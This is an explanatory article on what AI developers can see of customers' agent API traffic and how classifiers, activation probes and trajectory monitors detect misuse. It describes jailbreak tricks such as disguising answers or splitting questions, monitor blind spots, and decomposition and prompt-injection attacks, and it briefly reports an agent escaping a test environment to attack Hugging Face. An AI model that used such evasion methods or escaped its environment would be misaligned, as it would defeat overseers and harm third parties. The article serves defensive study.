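# What AI developers can learn from the API traffic of customers' agents

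## What does a developer see when a customer runs an agent on its model?

Companies that train large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to an internet address and receives the model's text in return. The customer never holds a copy of the model. Customers use the API to build coding assistants, help desks and research tools. Some of these products are agents, in which the model works through a task in many steps and acts on other computer systems.

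The companies forbid certain uses, such as fraud and computer intrusion, and monitor API traffic to find and stop them. Monitoring may also reveal an agent doing something its owner didn't ask for. The methods include classifiers (models that score a text for a particular kind of harm), monitors that follow an agent through a whole task, searches for patterns across many accounts, and account suspensions. These methods all use the text that goes into and out of the model and records about the account that sent it, and they don't show the company the computer on which a customer's agent is working.

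Here, the developer is the company that trains and serves the model. The customer builds the agent and calls the API. The end user is whoever uses the customer's product, such as a shopper typing into a store's chat window. The developer usually does not know who the end user is.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." To make an agent, the customer writes a program around the model, called the scaffold, that carries out actions for it. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can then write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The scaffold sends back text as the outcome, and this text is called the tool result.

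The loop runs like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a task and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call and stops.
3. The scaffold runs the operation and records the outcome.
4. The scaffold sends a new request, which contains the original task, the model's reply and the tool result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model gives a final answer, refuses, or reaches a length limit.

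One input together with its output is an exchange, and the whole sequence is an agent run.

Because of step 4, an agent that makes 40 tool calls, one per reply, sends the developer 41 separate requests, each a little longer than the last. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the API is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of the conversation, so the customer sends the full history every time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also presents resending the history as the basic method.

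Both companies can also store the conversation history themselves. Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a conversation until five minutes after its last request. OpenAI's customers can store a conversation, or link a request to the previous response by that response's ID. Even then, the customer's application is still responsible for managing sessions and carrying out the actions, according to *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), a paper on agent software.

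The scaffold's code supplies the history in each request. Scaffolds routinely shorten it, because long histories cost money and models can read only a limited amount at once. They can also insert replies that the model never gave. Anthropic's documentation allows this, and it has ordinary uses, such as showing the model an example of a good answer.

Since August 2026 Anthropic has narrowed this freedom on some models. When a model reasons before it answers, the API returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the system prompt, the tools or the earlier messages differ from those that produced the reasoning, though a customer can avoid the error by letting the API discard the reasoning. The check covers accounts opened from 31 August 2026 on several models, and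 all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic introduced it to stop rivals from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. For monitoring, the check shows only that a history has not changed since the model last reasoned over it, so it does not detect a tool result that was already false when the scaffold first sent it.

### One request in full

Northfield, an invented logistics firm, uses an agent to look after its servers. The agent has an email tool and a shell tool, which runs typed commands on a computer. The scaffold sends its third request partway through a job.

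| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request: system prompt (the customer's standing instructions) | You are the operations agent for Northfield Logistics. Keep the servers in good order. You may delete files that have a second copy elsewhere. Email the operations team when a job is done. |
| Request: tool definitions | `run_shell` runs a command on a Northfield server and returns the output; arguments `host` and `command`. `send_email` sends a message from the operations address; arguments `to`, `subject` and `body`. |
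| Request: history | The task: "The disk on db-03 is 96% full. Please free some space." Then the model's first call, to `run_shell`, asking which folders are largest, and the result: `/var/backups` holds 410 GB. Then its second call, asking for the contents of that folder. |
| Request: last tool result | A list of 90 daily database backups, and a note from the same folder: "Backups older than 30 days also go to off-site storage." |
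| Reply: reasoning | The backups fill most of the disk. The note says the old ones have an off-site copy, so my instructions let me delete them. I will remove those and then email the team. |
| Reply: tool call | `run_shell` with host `db-03` and command `find /var/backups -name "*.dump" -mtime +30 -delete` |

The command deletes every backup file more than 30 days old. This is sensible if the note is right, but harmful if the off-site copying stopped working last spring. The developer can see only part of this situation.

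| The developer sees | The developer does not see |
|---|---|
| The system prompt, with a company name and a permission to delete | Whether Northfield exists, or whether it wrote the prompt |
| The names and descriptions of the two tools | The code behind them, and whether `run_shell` reaches a real server, a practice machine or nothing at all |
| The history as the scaffold sent it | What the scaffold left out or rewrote |
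| The list of backups and the note about off-site copies | Whether the files exist, whether the note is true, and who owns the machine |
| The model's reasoning and the delete command | Whether the scaffold ran the command, and whether a person approved it first |
| The account, its payment details and the network address that the request came from | Who the end user is, here the person who reported the full disk |
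| The time of each request and the volume of traffic from the account | Which other models take part in the job, if they run elsewhere |
| Any later request that reports a result | What happened on the server and in the firm afterwards |

A company testing its agent on a dummy server could produce this same text.

Reasoning is the only item of which the developer has more than the customer. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the model's raw reasoning to the customer. The customer gets at most a summary, and on the newest models only on request. Anthropic has the full text, and its server decrypts the copy that the customer sends back so that the model can build on it.

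Account records can help a developer identify suspected misuse without knowing what happened on the customer's server. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using its models through fraudulent accounts to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites network addresses, data attached to the requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing as evidence. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, but a zero data retention agreement keeps the customer's content out of them.

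A developer can't tell from the traffic alone whether a tool result is true. In Anthropic's tutorial *Tool use with Claude*, the model calls a weather tool for San Francisco, but the sample program doesn't look up the weather. It returns a sentence the programmer typed in, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", and the model reports this as the current weather. In the traffic, this looks exactly like a real reading.

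The developer can't see who the end user is because the customer's software sits between them. OpenAI recommends but does not require that customers attach a safety identifier to their requests, a code that stays the same for each end user but doesn't name them. The account also may not belong to the business whose agent is running. Anthropic found one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the traffic of unrelated customers.

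A developer doesn't see the calls an agent makes to other developers' models, and a customer can easily use several. The customer can call a developer's model directly, through a cloud company that resells it, or through a service that offers hundreds of models behind one API. It can also run a model on its own machine, which creates no outside traffic. Most agent software lets a customer switch between these routes by changing a single setting, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their computers. If Northfield's scaffold sent the planning to one developer and the shell commands to another, each would see only its own part of the run and wouldn't know the other part existed.

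*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this limit. In the paper's model, the developer records the input, output, time, session and account for each call. It observes only what crosses the API, so it can't see the agent's tools, surroundings or outside actions. A person harmed by those actions sees the harm but not the model calls or the account. The paper calls this the observability gap.

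Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test, but the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. OpenAI would presumably have had less information if the agent had belonged to a customer.

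### Where the tools run

The developer sees more when it runs the tool itself. Anthropic hosts tools for searching the web, fetching pages and running code, and OpenAI offers hosted containers, which are temporary, closed-off computers for the same sort of work. Hosted tools run inside the developer's own systems, so the developer knows that a search took place and which pages came back, although it still cannot be sure that what the pages say is true.

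A tool's name doesn't reliably show where the tool runs. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for a shell tool, a file editor and tools that control a desktop or a browser, and it trains its models on them, but the customer's software carries out all calls to these tools. OpenAI's API can also connect a model to outside tool servers, which OpenAI treats as third parties with their own data policies.

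According to Anthropic, "the vast majority" of its tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves. This is unsurprising, because a hosted container can be used to analyse a spreadsheet but not to free space on Northfield's disk. Anthropic also sells a service called Managed Agents, in which it runs the scaffold too. It therefore knows far more about the run, but only for customers who use the service.

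### What Anthropic could learn from a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best public attempt to show how much a developer can learn about agents in general from traffic like this. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and on the public API, which has thousands of customers.

Anthropic wrote the scaffold of Claude Code, so it can follow a session from start to finish. It found that the median turn, measured from when the model starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent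 more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic could not calculate any of this for its customers' agents because, it writes, it has "no reliable way to associate independent requests" on the public API with one another as a session. The history sent with each request doesn't solve this, because scaffolds cut and rewrite histories, and one job may involve several copies of a model, each with a separate history, in an arrangement that only the customer knows. Anthropic therefore analyzed individual tool calls. It drew a random sample of 998,481 calls and had Claude read each one with the system prompt and history sent with it. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judged whether a person seemed to be involved. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

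Most of the results are reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a need for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, though this share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls.

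When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments, it found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so it treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But it also acknowledges that a customer may have people review the agent's work later, outside the API traffic. The figures would miss that review, so they are upper bounds only for oversight that leaves a trace in the text.

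High-risk calls are even harder to interpret. The group with the highest average risk score that Anthropic lists, 6.0, involved building software features that looked normal but secretly stole access keys. Anthropic suspects that many such calls were security tests. Another group involved trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, and Anthropic could not determine whether the trades were ever executed.

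The study's percentages describe actions rather than agents, because a coding agent that edits files 200 times in an afternoon has 200 chances of entering the sample, while an agent that sends one important email has one. To protect privacy, Anthropic also dropped every group with too few calls or too few customers, so a single criminal with an unusual method would not appear in the results. The study therefore gives a fair picture of ordinary use but no evidence of how much serious misuse there is. Anthropic calls for better methods of linking requests into sessions while protecting privacy.

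### Recall, false positive rate and base rate

A monitor is used to find the single criminal. It flags some cases and lets the rest pass. Three numbers describe its performance, and an example shows how they are related. Suppose customers carry out 10 harmful and 10,000 harmless agent runs in a day, and the monitor flags 8 of the harmful runs and 100 of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
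- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful: 10 of 10,010, or about 0.1%.

A reviewer who opens all 108 flagged runs will find 8 harmful ones. More than nine in ten flags are false alarms, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmless runs. Harmful runs are so rare that the 80% the monitor catches are far fewer than the 1% of harmless runs it flags by mistake.

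The count also depends on knowing which 10 runs were harmful. Testers know this for a set of test cases because they wrote the harmful ones themselves. In live traffic, the developer has only the flags and its reviewers' judgments of them. The two harmful runs that the monitor missed look like any others, and if one of them was Northfield's agent deleting the only copy of the firm's backups, the developer may never hear of it.

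## How does a classifier judge a single exchange?

A classifier gives each text a score that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold that the developer chose in advance, the developer's system blocks the exchange or sends it on for a closer check. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of how it builds its classifiers, beginning with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The classifiers in that paper guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

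### From a written policy to a classifier

Training a classifier takes a great many labelled examples, and real requests for help with such weapons are rare. Sharma and colleagues had language models write the examples instead:

1. Staff write the policy as a list of categories in plain language, called a constitution. It covers permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, as well as forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals.
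2. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, and then answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A model also invents new jailbreaks.
4. Researchers add ordinary harmless text and train a language model further on the whole labelled set.
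5. They run the result on everyday conversations and set the threshold so that it flags only a small share of them.

The permitted categories keep the classifier from flagging everything that mentions a chemical. When the policy changes, staff edit the list and repeat the steps.

The 2025 system had one classifier that scored the customer's input and another that scored the model's output as it streamed. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed the threshold. Streaming lets users read an answer as the model writes it, but the system can't take back words it has already sent. In one test, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

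The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. It also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, which made it impractical to use. A lighter version cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

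### Why the request and the answer belong together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness that further testing exposed in having two separate classifiers. The output classifier never received the request, so attackers could get the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the answer would pass for a recipe. Other attackers split a forbidden question into pieces and scattered them through a longer text, so the input looked harmless until the model put the pieces together.

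These tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that lower the model's performance less.

The remedy is an exchange classifier. It scores the request alone, then scores the answer in batches as the model writes it, each time with the request attached. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt as they did against the separate classifiers. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to process every answer.

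### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade reduces the compute needed. A lightweight classifier scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. A flag from the first classifier only triggers a second check, so the developer can let it flag far more exchanges than it could if each flag blocked a customer.

Cunningham and colleagues first used a small language model as the cheap classifier. They then replaced it with a linear probe, which doesn't read text at all. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

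z = w · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations at that token from all the model's layers, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The score z, called a logit, converts to a probability through 1/(1 + e^−z), so a score of 0 means even odds. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

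The probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If an answer begins harmlessly and turns harmful halfway, ordinary training would push the probe to give the harmless opening a high score. The researchers therefore averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. They also weighted each token's training error in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. The harmless opening of a harmful answer has a low score and so adds little to the training error, while a high score in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

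In the final system, the probe draws on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives 3 and the external classifier gives −4. The final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.15, or a 46% probability of harm. If the external classifier gives −1 instead, the final score is 1.2, or 77%. The external classifier can offset a high probe score, but only with a strongly negative score of its own. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the scores of the probe and the external classifier agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, and the combination stopped more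 attacks than either did alone.

If running the external classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier cascade took about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.433 units, because the small language model used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5%, so the new cascade takes about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. The external classifier then processes about 55,000 of every million exchanges.

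Only the probe checks the other 945,000. An attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the better classifier, so the cascade can catch only the attacks that the probe flags.

### How well the four versions did

Cunningham and colleagues measured each version's cost against their own build of the 2025 system. A separate column gives the number of vulnerabilities used to calculate each rate.

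| Version | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Vulnerabilities and queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
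| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute needed to run classifiers has fallen by a large amount, and this finding is well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The improvement in security is less certain, because the rates are based on so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as easy to break as the original design, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and about one time in nine they would find one or none by chance. The researchers also changed the tests for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions and raising the top reward to $35,000.

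Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals. That figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, and the two middle versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, which the researchers defined as an attack that succeeded on all eight of their test questions. The questions were all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model listed the key points in answers from a model without safeguards. The answer a tester obtained succeeded if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a high-risk vulnerability. One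 tester found the only such vulnerability, after 30 hours.

The result also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade with the small language model either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. By May 2026, an automated attack worked on deployed classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of this attack with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past the latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability.

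Anthropic now thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Some of that detection requires monitoring more than one exchange at a time.

### What changes when the input is very long

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, which Google DeepMind ran into when it trained probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It trained most of the probes on short inputs, then tested them on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request sat before, after or between large amounts of harmless code.

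The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. In a 900,000-token input, a harmful request of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of that average, so it barely changes the result. Taking the highest score instead avoids this, but in a long input a harmless token is much more likely to score high by accident. As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The weights are learned and favour the most informative tokens.

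| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Probe, weighted average over the whole input | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Probe, peak of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe, best ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Weighted-average probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
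| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did nearly as well without that training, and running it costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to run Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but unlike in Anthropic's, a confident probe can flag an input by itself. Only the uncertain cases, about 8%, went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error are wide. Google has used the findings to put probes into Gemini products.

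Determined attackers remain a problem. When another model reworded the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them.

Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average, and the moving-average probe in Google's test flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs. Google's probe draws on only one layer of the model, though, while Anthropic's draws on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes, so their comparison doesn't show how well Anthropic's probe handles much longer inputs. The low refusal rate on live traffic suggests that false alarms are rare, but it isn't broken down by length.

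### What is different about an agent's exchanges

An agent's input grows as the scaffold resends the history, so the classifier scores much of the same text again at every step. This gives it repeated chances to catch harmful content, but one alarming line in an old tool result can also trigger refusals for the rest of the run. Even if exchanges were independent, a refusal rate of 0.05% per exchange would interrupt about 2% of runs with 41 requests.

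We can learn little about agents' API traffic from the 2025 and January 2026 papers. Sharma and colleagues list their chatbot setting, with its preset questions, as a limitation, and Cunningham and colleagues followed the same procedure. Both groups set their thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, which look nothing like an agent's log of shell commands.

Google's study comes closer on length and on code. Its long inputs were mostly code, and the selected probe flagged 0.7% of a test set of short, ordinary coding requests. But the study covered only inputs and didn't test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a run.

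Neither Google's study nor *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested tool results written by strangers. An agent that reads web pages or incoming email adds text to the exchange that neither the customer nor the end user wrote. If a page describes how to make a poison, a classifier has to distinguish an agent that came across the page from one whose user sent it there. In Google's long inputs, the dangerous text was always the request itself, and the surrounding code was harmless.

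Google tested the selected probe on multi-turn attacks that began innocently and became openly malicious by the end, and the probe missed about a quarter of them. This only partly tests whether the probe can catch harm done through harmless-looking steps, because every step in an agent run can look routine while the sequence does damage. Catching that requires a monitor that judges the whole run.

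When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its *System Card* (2026) described a probe and an external classifier for hacking. Both follow the same design as the weapons classifiers, but their training data is weighted towards long agent tasks. Anthropic tested them on ExploitBench, which gives an agent up to 300 turns to build a working attack on a browser component. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average.

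This is strong evidence that a classifier can work on agent traffic when the task is plainly offensive and nobody is hiding it. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, who would try to hide what they were doing. A customer also keeps whatever the agent produced before the flag. A reward programme of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

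### Why chemistry is easier to judge than hacking

Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. A chemistry student doesn't need them, and a company's permission wouldn't make them safe to share. A policy can therefore allow explanations of how a class of chemicals works and prohibit instructions for producing a restricted one in quantity. Because this distinction depends on content, the exchange itself contains most of the information needed to classify it.

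Hacking is different because defenders do the same things as attackers. A security firm hired by a bank to test its network will break in, take over accounts and move from machine to machine, using the same commands as a thief. In a July 2026 explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". An exchange may contain a claim about this, but the classifier can't check it.

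Google's results show how similar the two kinds of request are. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the security questions.

A developer that judges hacking by content has to decide how much legitimate work to block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses, which include authorised security testing, low-risk uses, and benign uses such as debugging. For Fable 5, it chose to block the high-risk group and, as a safety margin, much of the low-risk group. Blocked requests usually go to a less capable model. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes the safeguards for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model.

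A classifier's line between allowed and blocked requests is hard to defend, whether it is strict or lenient. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and calls the work routine defence. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

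Biology falls between chemistry and hacking in how well a classifier can judge a request by its content alone. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then rewrote the constitution to spell out permitted uses and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the reduction came in areas where the content is enough to judge a request, such as questions about symptoms and lab results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because legitimate work in these fields can involve the same steps as dangerous work. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic plans to give researchers it has vetted access for work in these fields.

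## How does a monitor judge a whole agent run?

A trajectory monitor judges an agent's run as it unfolds. It is usually a language model that reads the messages so far and rates how suspicious they are. It can therefore catch a suspicious sequence of ordinary office tasks. For example, an agent that searches for a company's staff portal, drafts an email about a security update and opens an email account may be preparing to steal passwords.

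*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines exactly what such a monitor has to do and tests 17 versions.

### View, cadence and score

The three Oxford researchers treat a run as a numbered list of messages, each with a sender, a receiver and some text. Tool calls and tool results count as messages too. Three choices then define a monitor:

- **View:** which part of the run it reads. This could be the agent's latest message, the whole run so far, or only the text that came from users and tools.
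- **Cadence:** which messages it scores. It could score every message, or only those the agent writes.
- **Score:** what it rates. Every score in the study ends up on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clearly malicious).

The monitor flags the run when a score reaches a threshold that the developer has set. The researchers write the position of the first flag as

t* = the first scored message t at which σ_t ≥ θ

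where σ_t is the score at message t and θ is the threshold. If no score reaches the threshold, t* is infinite.

A monitor can flag only the messages it scores, so one that scores only user messages and tool results never flags the agent's own decisions. How much of the run the monitor sees at each step greatly affects how much text it reads. In a run of 41 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 41 messages. One that rereads the whole run so far at every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 41 = 861 messages, or 21 times as many.

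### The harm window

Most earlier tests gave a monitor credit for flagging a harmful run at any point. Pramod and colleagues also check whether the flag came at a useful time. Their harm window runs from E, the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself, to O_exec, the first tool call once the agent has committed to the final harmful goal.

One of their example runs has 72 messages, numbered from 0. A user wants to steal a company's financial data, so they split the job into small requests and mix in unrelated, harmless ones. The company and the data are fictional.

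| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says it will look up the company's staff portal | Early |
| 14 | Writes a phishing email but doesn't send it | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff | Timely (the window opens) |
| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | Timely |
| 67 | Commits to mailing the financial data to the attacker | Timely |
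| 68 | Makes the tool call that sends it | Timely (the window closes) |
| 71 | Reports that the job is done | Late |

The phishing email at message 14 doesn't open the window because the researchers count an unsent draft as preparation. A flag at message 25 earns the same credit as one at message 67, although by message 67 the agent has collected passwords and broken into the portal. A flag can therefore count as timely and stop the final theft, but come too late to prevent some of the harm.

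A good monitor puts as many first flags as possible inside the window while rarely flagging harmless runs. In symbols, with W for the window:

maximise P(t* is in W, given a harmful run)
subject to P(t* is finite, given a harmless run) ≤ 0.1

The second line caps the false positive rate at 10%. Recall is the sum of the early, timely and late shares.

### What the Oxford benchmark contains

The benchmark has 6,219 runs and covers two kinds of threat. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, as in the example. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction is in a tool result, such as an email, and the agent follows it as though the user had given it.

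Split tasks account for 1,165 of the runs, about half of them harmful. In another 582 harmful runs, the researchers mixed unrelated requests in with the harmful ones. A further 1,644 runs begin as copies of a harmful run, but the agent then refuses to continue. The remaining 2,828 contain an injected instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 runs, and ignores it and finishes the user's task in the other 947.

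The researchers took the user requests and the openings of the injection runs from existing test sets. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote nearly everything else, including the tool results in the split tasks. Claude Opus 5 marked where the window opens in each harmful split task. A second model independently marked 40 of these runs and chose the same message in 27.

Fourteen of the 17 monitors are general language models with different prompts. The other three use guard models, ready-made classifiers that check text against a list of harms. The prompted monitors differ most in what they judge. Content-framed monitors rate how malicious the requests and other text are, taken together, while action-framed monitors rate what the agent has just done and use the rest only as context.

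### What the monitors caught

The study's main measure is AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run has a higher top score than a randomly chosen harmless run, with ties counting as half. For example, if two harmful runs peak at 9 and 6 and two harmless runs peak at 7 and 3, the harmful run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

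AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. So the table also gives recall and the share of harmful runs whose first flag fell inside the window, both at a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless runs. All five monitors run on Gemma 4.

| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Recall | In window | Injection: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's latest message, judges the action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
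| Reads the whole run, judges the latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks quotes from the run, judges the agent from them | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |
| Reads the whole run, judges the combined intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Reads only user and tool text, judges the intent | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 0.511 | – | – |

A dash means that no threshold kept false positives to 10% or less. The content-framed monitor that reads the whole run gave 63% of the harmless injection runs the top score of 10, so any threshold that flagged anything also flagged at least those runs.

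The two whole-run monitors receive the same history, but one is asked about the overall intention of the tasks and the other about the agent's current action. Asking about the current action instead of the overall intention barely lowers performance on split tasks and raises the AUC on injection from near chance to 0.985. The same pattern appeared with every model tested with both prompts, though it was much weaker with the smallest model.

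The drop to 0.52 depends partly on how the researchers defined a harmless injection run, which is one where the agent ignored a malicious instruction. A content-framed monitor reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent obeys it. Most harmless traffic contains no such instruction, so this monitor would probably raise fewer false alarms in practice than the test suggests. It still couldn't show whether an agent had obeyed an injected instruction.

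Guard models had a similar problem. Meta's Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of about 0.91 on split tasks but 0.80 on injection. Its list of harms has no category for an agent that obeys someone other than its user.

A small model can do some of this monitoring. When prompted to judge the latest action, a model with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.90 on split tasks. But on injection, its first flag fell inside the window in only 26% of harmful runs, compared with 94% for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

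Language models do much worse as judges on some other tests. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested monitors on 72 agent runs, 38 of which broke a safety rule. A language model judging one step at a time caught 53% of the violations and flagged 38% of the safe runs. The paper's own monitor, a statistical model that predicts where a run is heading, caught 95% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and flagged 12% of the safe runs. The test is small, so 12% of the safe runs is only four runs.

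### Why so many flags come early

Injected instructions are easy to place in time because the window is usually two messages long, covering the agent's decision and its tool call. In a split task, the window is typically ten messages long, yet no monitor in the table placed its first flag within it in more than half of the harmful runs.

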